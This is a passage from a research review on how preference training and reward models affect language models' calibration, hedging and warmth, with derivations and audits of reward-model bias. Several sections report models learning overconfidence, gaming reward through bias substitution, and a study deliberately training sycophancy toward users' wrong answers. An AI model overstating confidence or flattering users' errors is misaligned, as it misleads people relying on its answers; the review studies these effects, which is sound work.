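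Slocum and colleagues emphasise the penalty, which rewards both variety and staying close to what the starting model would write. Both rewards have the same weight, $\beta$, and a weight of 0.1 on variety is a tenth of what matching the raters' split would require. If the weight on variety were 1 and the other stayed at 0.1, answer A in the 60/40 example would end up at 61%. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty merely opposes. That describes ordinary RLHF better, since removing the penalty makes collapse worse. The three accounts share one formula, however, and differ mainly in which part of it they propose to change.

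A model can also match its raters' preferences without being calibrated about facts. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls a nodule benign, a model that gives that answer 60% of the time matches the raters, whatever the chance of cancer. Xiao and colleagues want models to match raters only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion. Slocum and colleagues prove that their modified objective can produce "well-calibrated" models, by which they mean models calibrated to the population's preferences.

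Preference collapse therefore doesn't by itself imply overconfidence about facts. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the collapse generalises, so that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two answers does the same with the options of an exam question, whether or not its choice is right. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which covers only the answers that received a reward, so it needs evidence from trained models.

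### Stated confidence and proper scoring

Ratings can also act directly on the confidence a model puts into words. Suppose an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$. Raters give $v$ points for a right answer and a bonus of $b \times c$ for sounding sure. The expected rating is

$$vq + bc$$

The first term doesn't depend on $c$, so the rating is highest when the model claims 100% confidence, whatever the true odds. This holds for any positive bonus, provided nothing else in the rating depends on stated confidence.

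A drift penalty makes this result less extreme. Suppose an unhedged wording scores 0.2 points more than a hedged one and the penalty's weight is $\beta = 0.1$. Training then multiplies the odds of the unhedged wording by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that used to hedge 80% of its shaky answers and 20% of its solid ones would now hedge 35% and 3%. A hedge would be a stronger sign that an answer is shaky, but most shaky answers would no longer have one.

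The Brier score has the opposite effect. The expected penalty for stating $c$ when the true probability is $q$ is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when $c = q$. With a true probability of 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. A score that is best only when the model reports the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, because a model can also bring it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

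If the model receives both the bonus $bc$ and the Brier penalty, its best report is a compromise, $q + b/2$, capped at 100%. A bonus of 0.2 therefore inflates reports by ten points, except near the top of the scale, where the cap applies. Below the cap, a reader who knew the bonus could subtract the inflation. A proper score thus limits the damage from a rating that rewards certainty, as long as something checks the answers.

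Pretraining already uses a proper score, the logarithmic score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated: if scaling all of a model's higher probabilities up or down would reduce its loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. SFT and the fitting of reward models use the same kind of loss. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, a reward model with enough data learns that proportion, and an SFT model that imitates a mixture of hedged and unhedged answers learns the mixture. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that SFT on limited data can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, and that the error must shrink as the model approaches its target. Neither SFT nor reward-model fitting inherently pushes a model towards certainty. That pressure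 arises when a language model is trained to maximise the reward model's score.

### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about tests. Most benchmarks are what they call binary graders, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess could be right, however unsure the model is.

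Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q > t$. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90% it costs nine. The threshold has to appear in the instructions because the right amount of caution depends on it. With hidden penalties, a bold model would win some tests and a cautious one others, and neither would be best overall.

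Partial credit for abstaining works the same way. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns none, the model should guess only when its chance of being right exceeds 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and reports that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

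Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chat answers from 1 to 10. The researchers suspect that under its rubric, an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

The proof applies directly to RLVR with all-or-nothing rewards, such as the ten points or zero in Tulu 3. It applies less directly to ratings, because human raters can reward a model for admitting uncertainty, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories. Their claim about chatbots in general rests partly on a sociological argument that developers want to rank high on leaderboards that reward guessing. The proof also covers only the choice between answering and abstaining. Binary grading, like RLVR,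 scores hedged and unhedged answers alike, so it gives a model a reason to guess but no reason to hide its doubt. A model would have a reason to hide doubt if the score included something like the bonus for sounding sure.

### Averaging over contexts

Warmth can disappear even if raters value it highly where it matters. Suppose raters prefer plain answers by 0.2 points on 90% of prompts, such as requests to convert ounces to grams, and warm answers by 1.0 point on the other 10%, such as the message from the woman with the lung nodule. If the reward model can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it has to give warmth a single value:

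$$0.9 \times (-0.2) + 0.1 \times 1.0 = -0.08$$

Plain answers come out 0.08 points ahead of warm ones on every prompt. If a model starts out warm half the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces this to 31%, and training at $\beta = 0.01$ reduces it to 0.03%, whether the user is a frightened patient or a cook. With these numbers, training favours plain answers unless emotional prompts make up at least a sixth of the total.

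At $\beta = 0.1$, a system that can distinguish emotional prompts from others would be warm on more than 99.9% of the emotional prompts and 12% of the others, and both groups of raters would be happier. Warmth is lost in the first case because the system lacks this information, not because raters dislike warmth.

Pairwise comparisons make the problem worse, because they record which answer won but not by how much. Suppose the frightened minority preferred warmth by 5 points and everyone else preferred plainness by 0.3. Warmth would be better by 0.23 points on average, but plain answers would still win about 52% of comparisons, because even an overwhelming preference counts as only one win. Skobelev and colleagues cite a related result, that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many others they beat on each ballot.

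How well this describes a real chatbot depends on the prompt. The woman says she is terrified, so a capable reward model has enough information if its training data included enough messages like hers. If another patient pasted in the same report without comment, nothing in her prompt would distinguish her from a medical student, and some averaging would be unavoidable unless the chatbot asked.

### Conditions for no erosion

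The same formulas show when hedging and warmth should survive. If a hedged and an unhedged answer earn equal rewards, their relative probability does not change at any $\beta$. A strong drift penalty also helps preserve both traits. At $\beta = 1$, a 0.2-point bonus moves an even split only to 55/45. Warmth should also survive if the reward model can recognise the prompts that call for it and was trained on ratings from people who value it there.

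For uncertainty, much depends on whether raters notice errors. Let an unhedged answer earn a bonus $b$ but lose $k$ points if the rater finds that it is wrong, which happens for a share $d$ of wrong answers. A hedged answer earns nothing extra and loses nothing. The unhedged wording has the higher expected rating only when

$$q > 1 - \frac{b}{dk}$$

If an unhedged answer earns a bonus of 0.2, an unhedged error that the rater catches incurs a penalty of 1, and the rater catches every error, the model maximises its expected rating by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. If the rater catches only a quarter of the errors, the threshold falls to 20%, so the model gets a higher expected rating by not hedging even when its answer has a 75% chance of being wrong. Theory therefore predicts that calibration will erode most on questions that raters can't check, such as what a scan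 report means.

### From the optimum to a trained model

These derivations describe where training would end if it worked perfectly. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the global optimum. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, so a change that raises the rating on one prompt can also change the answers to others. Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum, which should leave a model less extreme than the formula implies.

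A model that cannot represent the ideal distribution can also end up worse than the formula implies. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as $\beta$ gets smaller, training such a model tends to make it score well by giving nearly the same answer every time, even though the ideal would keep the starting model's variety among valid answers. However, Lambert describes how reinforcement learning can leave old knowledge intact, since it only has to move probability to some high-reward answers. That would make it more likely that abilities which seem to be missing after training are dormant rather than lost.

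Training can also have effects that differ from those of lowering the temperature. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) covers reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including 121 where the model's most common answer was wrong but a right one sometimes appeared. When correct answers were rewarded, accuracy on these problems rose by 49.9 percentage points, and the wrong answer that had been most common fell from 28% of attempts to 11%. A lower temperature would have made that answer more common. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer caused collapse, as the 60/40 example would suggest, because that reward reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. Neither reward was a human rating, but the contrast shows that the effect of training depends heavily on what is rewarded.

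The derivations also assume the reward gaps, including the 0.2-point bonus for sounding sure. Only the ratings can show whether raters mark down hedges, and by how much.

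## Audits of preference data and reward models

Researchers can estimate how much raters penalise hedges or reward kind phrases by counting such phrases in the answers that raters chose and rejected. These counts reflect people's real choices, but the two answers usually differ in much more than their wording. Researchers can also compare a trained reward model's scores for two versions of the same answer. The versions can differ only in wording, but the scores are only predictions of people's judgements.

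### Hedges in human choices

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets for the hedges and strengtheners on their list. The datasets were OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and summarisation feedback, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, and a synthetic set of instructions and answers. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, and most comparisons contain no hedge.

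The annotators preferred plain text to both emphatic and hedged text. In direct pairings, they chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener (an expression of certainty). Hedged text did worst, winning 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. A model could therefore please these annotators by dropping its hedges, without adding strengtheners.

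These counts don't control for quality. If the hedged texts were also more often wrong or vague, annotators may have rejected some of them for that reason, and the counts would overstate their dislike of hedging itself. Without a correction for quality, a 9% difference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1 to 0.2 points under the Bradley-Terry model, depending on whether it is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. That is close to the 0.2-point bonus that removed more than half of the hedges on shaky answers in the earlier calculation.

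### A larger penalty in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions asking for the capital of a country, each paired with only the opening phrase of a reply, such as "I think it's". Over 183 such pairs, its mean score was 4.03 for plain phrases, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for hedges.

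Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged phrases implies that raters would choose the plain phrase 99.7% of the time, but the annotators were close to evenly split. The reward model may have exaggerated a faint pattern in its training data. The test probably also contributed to the gap, because the replies stopped before naming a city and the model could score only the phrase. In the human data, a hedge is usually a few words in a much longer text.

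Leng and colleagues used complete answers and changed only the stated confidence. They started from RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to each prompt to rate confidence from 0 to 10, and a random score to the end of each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). For example, a reward model might score the same advice on cleaning a car twice, once with "Confidence: 9" at the end and once with "Confidence: 2".

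A reward model that encouraged calibration could reasonably give a higher score to the confident version of the better answer, but it should give a higher score to the low-confidence version of the worse answer. All the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested tended to score the high-confidence version higher in both cases, though to different degrees. When the better answer carried low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they did without the confidence lines. Leng and colleagues found the same bias in a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO when they used its probabilities as an implicit reward, so the problem isn't confined to separate reward models.

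The bias was weaker without the added instruction. Leng and colleagues also note that preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably did not learn this bias from people's reactions to such scores. They may have generalised from the wording of confident answers, or from other text in which a high number marks something good. The test shows that a reward model can push stated confidence up regardless of the answer's quality, but it is weaker evidence of how the model scores "I think" in ordinary prose.

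### Hedged right answers against confident wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether a hedge can outweigh correctness. They used questions with known answers from four benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The plain version began "The answer is", and the hedged one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four combinations in this order:

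$$r(\text{right, plain}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, plain})$$

This standard allows a hedged correct answer to score lower than a confident correct one, but not lower than a confident wrong one.

The five reward models included the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues tested, which is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The other four, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), were newer and near the top of the field. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, then repeated the test with a hedge added to the right answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

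| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Same, after correction | Correlation of favoured confidence label with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When the hedged and unhedged versions gave the same wrong answer, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases.

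The older DeBERTa model had the smallest penalty, partly because it was often near chance on these questions and had little accuracy to lose. With complete answers, it scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version in 49% to 79% of cases, depending on the benchmark and on whether it could rank the plain answers correctly. The test on opening phrases had implied 99.7%. For the three Skywork models, the range with complete answers was 79% to 100%. Newer reward models are better at recognising right answers, but in this test they also penalised hedges more.

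Extra length is unlikely to explain the penalty. The hedge adds seven words, and some newer reward models give long answers lower scores. But when Fein and colleagues made correct answers to mathematics problems nearly three times as long, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, whereas the hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 27.1 points.

The AllenAI model was an exception on one benchmark, PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. It scored wrong answers there higher with a hedge than without one 62.6% of the time, but only 5.6% of the time in mathematics. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always produce a penalty for hedging, and the penalty can vary by subject within one reward model. The audit covers only one fairly strong hedge, on questions with a single short answer, so it doesn't show how a reward model would score a paragraph explaining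 why a scan report isn't enough to tell whether a nodule is cancer.

### Taking the penalty out

To correct the bias without retraining, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to hedging. The method has three steps:

1. Run the reward model on matched plain and hedged answers, and record its final-layer activation at the last token of each.
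2. Subtract the average activation for plain answers from the average for hedged ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction $\mathbf{p}$.
3. When scoring a new answer with activation $\mathbf{h}$, use the altered activation below instead.

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the activation's entire component along $\mathbf{p}$. The accuracy lost to hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative figure means hedged right answers did better than plain ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

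The correction also made the scores depend more on whether a hedge was appropriate. On MMLU questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, the corrected model scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time. On questions it ranked wrongly, the figure was 34%, down from 99% before the correction. The reward model apparently had some information about which questions it was likely to rank wrongly, but the penalty for hedging had masked it. The improvement was uneven, and in mathematics Skywork-Qwen-8B still scored the plain version higher on 61% of the questions it got wrong.

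Fein and colleagues also repeated a version of Leng and colleagues' test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had ranked the right answer first. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Applying the correction at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged. A reward model can mix useful information about confidence with a bias towards confidence, and too strong a correction removes both.

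### Warmth in five preference datasets

Cheng and colleagues ran the largest audit of warmth. They applied their SocioT scores, which estimate the kind of speaker a text suggests, to five preference datasets. Developers use three of them in training: Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI model. The other two record people's choices between chatbots. They are a set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site later renamed LMArena, and PRISM, which covers about 1,500 people in 75 countries.

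Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts and found that the preferred ones were less warm, more socially distant and less human-sounding. The differences were statistically significant but small. The largest gap in human-like tone was in PRISM, where the preferred answers scored about 4% lower. PRISM includes many questions about contested values, and people may not want a chatbot to sound like someone with opinions on them. The differences between preferred and rejected answers did not vary significantly with participants' age, gender, race or familiarity with chatbots.

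Greetings were the exception, as the preferred replies to them in PRISM sounded 3% more human than the rejected ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the replies "Hi! How can I help you?" and "State your query."

They also sorted the Chatbot Arena prompts into ten topics. Answers about life advice sounded more human than answers about coding, but in both topics people preferred the less human-sounding answers. Life advice is the topic closest to the message from the frightened woman with the scan report, so this is some evidence that the pattern extends to personal questions. But the analysis used the score for human-like tone, which correlates only moderately with warmth, and someone asking for life advice may not be in distress.

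Many of these votes may have been cast for reasons other than tone. In one Chatbot Arena example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous. The rejected reply is "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one lists ways to do it. In another example, the rejected chatbot claims to be 30 years old. Friendly phrases may be more common in answers that are empty or false, and the audit counts each rejection of such an answer as a vote against human-like tone.

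Cheng and colleagues give a better idea of how much tone itself matters. They trained a version of Llama 3 to sound less human, then showed people its answers beside the original's on 500 prompts where the difference in tone was clear. People preferred the less human-sounding answer on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Those who preferred the new version often called it less wordy or more to the point, and it also left out pleasantries and follow-up questions. They may have objected mostly to padding, which a warm answer doesn't need.

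### Where warmth is preferred

Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people preferred more empathetic language when using a chatbot for emotional support. They also found that the chosen answers in RewardBench's chat category sounded significantly more human than the rejected ones. In one case, a reply that opened with "Sure, I can help with that!" was chosen over one that answered directly. Chat makes up a quarter of the overall RewardBench score, so a developer who picks a reward model by that score could favour a friendlier tone, even though the preference datasets lean slightly against it.

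Neither result contradicts the averages from the five datasets, which can hide a strong preference for warmth among a minority of users.

To control for content, *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to questions about personal values in different styles, including warm or cold and confident or unconfident. The study tested two Skywork reward models and four chat models acting as judges. When given no information about the user, the six models tended to favour cold, formal and hard-to-read answers, though the bias was significant for only some of them. The paper's findings on confidence are inconsistent. The results section reports a preference for confident answers specifically in GPT-4.1-Mini, while the discussion reports that five of the six models tended to favour verbose and confident answers.

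Ghate and colleagues then told the models each user's values and preferred style. The best models picked the right answer more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant facts, but less than 75% of the time when given a full profile with about 200 statements of the user's values. Accuracy was about 3% lower for warmth than for the other styles. These models can follow a preference for warmth when someone states it plainly, but they often miss it among other information. In training, comparisons usually come without a profile, so the reward model has to infer the preference from the prompt.

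A reward model can favour cold answers and still encourage sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of their five reward models could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. No single direction in the activations accounted for this, and trying to remove one also made the models agree less with users who were right.

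### From a reward to a trained model

An audit can show which wording a reward model favours, and sometimes by how much, but a language model trained with that reward model may not adopt the wording. The outcome also depends on how often the language model already hedges, how strongly training penalises drift from the original model, and what else the reward model scores highly. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the biases they found.

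Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, ran such a test by training a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that had lost 27.1 points of accuracy when right answers were hedged. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the chat model's stated confidence and accuracy were still at their original levels. A strong bias in an audit therefore need not produce a measurable change in the next round of training. The result doesn't show that the reward model is harmless, because the chat model's developer had already fine-tuned it, which may have left few hedges to remove.

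Lamparth and colleagues then added a penalty for length, deducting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The researchers call this bias substitution, in which blocking one easy way to gain reward pushes the model towards another. An audit that checked only the reward model's length bias would have missed the effect on confidence.

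They also prove a general limit on audits that use a fixed set of answers. After a developer corrects a bias in a reward model, no score computed on that set can show whether the correction worked, moved the bias to another trait or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. One reason is that training leads the language model to write answers unlike those in the set. Another is that training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while a ranking test measures only their order. None of 30 published methods for correcting such biases came with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or using the reward to pick the best of many sampled answers, and then measuring several traits at once. Fein and colleagues ran a best-of-many check for their length correction, but not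 for their hedging correction.

When a bias does carry over, it can also increase hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after DPO on pairs labelled by an AI judge. Across three tests for false descriptions, "appears to be" and its variants became 2.1 times as common, and "seems to be" and its variants 4.1 times. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose on all three tests. If the judge was marking down answers that described objects missing from the picture, this fits the earlier prediction that hedges survive when the rater catches errors. But the counts don't show whether the new hedges were attached to the details the model had got wrong.

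## Comparisons of calibration and hedging before and after fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning damages calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from a subset of MMLU before and after post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows text prediction). The base model's token confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

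Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite these plots for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, but one comparison of one model is weak support for it. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The plots also compare the model only before and after all of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of ratings from the effect of SFT. The chat format may also contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

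OpenAI's method of calculating ECE makes the error look small compared with the figures in later studies. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options, A to D, whereas most researchers bin only the probability of the option the model chose. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.40 by the usual method. By OpenAI's method, the probabilities are 40 points too high for the chosen options and on average 13 points too low for the other three, which gives a weighted average of 0.20. GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 might therefore have been considerably higher by the usual method.

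### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

Leng and colleagues asked models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, two SFT models gave fairly spread-out ratings. Versions of those models trained further, one with PPO and the other with DPO, gave mostly high ratings.

For their main experiment, Leng and colleagues trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. They also tested a released DPO version of the same Mistral model. The results below are for questions that the models answered without reasoning first.

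| Dataset | Llama accuracy, SFT → PPO | Llama ECE, SFT → PPO | Mistral accuracy, SFT → DPO | Mistral ECE, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 9.0% → 8.9% | 0.863 → 0.870 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 88.2% → 89.2% | 0.095 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 77.4% → 76.8% | 0.163 → 0.177 |
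| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 57.0% → 61.8% | 0.331 → 0.291 |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 49.1% → 48.5% | 0.508 → 0.515 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 50.3% → 49.1% | 0.413 → 0.432 |

Leng and colleagues write that PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC, but their figures are mixed. In the Llama model, PPO lowered ECE on four of the six datasets, and on five when the model reasoned before answering. In the Mistral model, PPO raised ECE on five of the six, though never by more than 0.017, and DPO raised it on four.

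Much of this variation comes from accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the ECE and accuracy in the table gives the average confidence. For the Llama model, that sum rose on all six datasets, by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. PPO did make the model state higher confidence, as the plots of its ratings suggest, but on four datasets its accuracy rose by more, so the gap shrank. With DPO, the Mistral model's ECE also moved in the opposite direction from its accuracy, rising on the four datasets where accuracy fell and falling on the other two.

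By the same calculation, the Llama model's average stated confidence before PPO was already 87% or more on every dataset, which left little room for it to rise. On GSM8K it was about 98%, although the model got only one answer in eight right. The model's AUROC was at most 0.61, so its confidence ratings were already poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the overconfidence in this experiment came from the base model or SFT.

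Ordinary PPO training never asked these models to rate their confidence, so the reward model never scored such a rating. Leng and colleagues also ran a version of PPO that added this request to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and let the unmodified reward model score the whole reply, including the rating. The Llama model learned to give the top rating to almost everything, with an average confidence of about 99% or more on every dataset and an AUROC close to 0.5.

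This run is the study's best evidence that a reward model's bias towards confident answers can pass to the model it trains. The effect was much weaker in Mistral, where average confidence rose by less than three points on each dataset. Leng and colleagues trained Mistral with five times the drift penalty and one fifth the learning rate, both of which should limit the change. But the two runs also used different reward models, so these settings may not fully explain the difference.

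### Hedges across the stages of training

A model could also stop hedging without changing the scores it gives itself. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by giving their exam questions to models from different stages of training. From the GPT-3 family, they chose davinci, a base model; text-davinci-002, which they class as an SFT model; and text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. They also compared the base Llama 2 models with the chat models that Meta made from them by SFT and RLHF.

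The base and SFT models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF models used more strengtheners than hedges. The GPT-3 comparison is more informative because it includes an SFT model, which still had the base model's pattern. The Llama 2 comparison has no SFT model, so SFT could have caused the reversal there. Even the GPT-3 models may differ in more than the training method.

Zhou and colleagues show the reversal in a chart without giving counts. It could result from fewer hedges, more strengtheners, or both. They audited preference data and found a bias against hedges but none in favour of strengtheners, so we would expect only the number of hedges to change.

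Of the nine chat models in the main experiment, six used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. The smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Anthropic's Claude, used more hedges. Averaged over all nine models, 20% of answers had a strengthener and 14% had a hedge.

These proportions also depend heavily on the prompts. Forty of the 49 prompts asked the model to express its certainty, so the experiment mostly shows which phrases a model picks when asked for one. With the plain exam prompt, only 5% of the chat models' answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. The share rose to 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when it asked for certainty. Chat models can evidently produce such phrases, so the ability seems not to have been lost. But base models might use them just as rarely with the plain prompt, so these figures can't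 show that RLHF made hedges rare.

The comparison also does not show whether the base models hedged where they were likely to be wrong. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, including hesitant ones who know the answer. If its hedges were unrelated to its errors, readers would lose little information without them.

### When ratings added little

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, followed one model, LLaMA-7B, through SFT and RLHF. They measured token confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

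Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the loss of calibration. The loss was largest with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 examples. It was smaller with OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. On MMLU, one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved on the base model's calibration, but further passes made it worse.

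In theory, SFT does not push a model towards certainty, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it can when the dataset is small and repetitive and the model trains on it several times. They found that Alpaca's answers cluster tightly in meaning, while OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread, and they attribute the difference in how much the datasets harm calibration to this. Their explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

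Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, training with PPO for three epochs, and found no significant further rise in ECE. More epochs made no difference. They call this surprising and conclude that RLHF may do no further harm to a model that SFT has already changed.

The lack of harm from RLHF may also be partly due to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Zhu and colleagues used it for PPO to save computing power. LoRA protected calibration in their SFT experiments, where ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training went on, while full fine-tuning made calibration visibly worse. The ratings were also unusual because GPT-4, not a person, ranked the answers. Still, the experiment separates the effects of SFT and RLHF, which the GPT-4 plots do not, and SFT accounts for nearly all the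 damage to calibration.

A deliberately bad reward also had little effect. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response gained one point for agreeing with the planted answer and lost one for contradicting it. Hedging earned 0.2 points, and words of high certainty could add as much as 0.5.

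After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured token confidence on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct trivia answers | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 53.9% |
| GRPO with the sycophantic reward | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 54.9% |

The rise of 0.006 over the original model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and a difference this small could easily be chance. Sahoo describes it as a consistent direction of change and uses "calibration collapse" for the state it is heading towards.

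The result also doesn't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless. The intervals are about 0.05 wide, so a real rise of 0.02 could go undetected. The model was also resistant to the training. In a check beforehand, it corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that longer training or a stronger signal would have a larger effect. The test may also have missed an effect because the MMLU questions contained no user's opinion for the model to give in to. If the woman with the scan report told a model trained to give in to users that her nodule was surely nothing, its confidence might shift in a way that these questions can't measure.

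### Overconfidence without ratings

If ratings were the main cause of overconfidence, training without them should leave calibration unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows a test of this because it scores answers only for correctness. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students.

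Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and barely varied between answers. ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, so Ma and colleagues also calculated the error using only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. This figure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, which shows that a reward involving no human opinion had made the model more overconfident.

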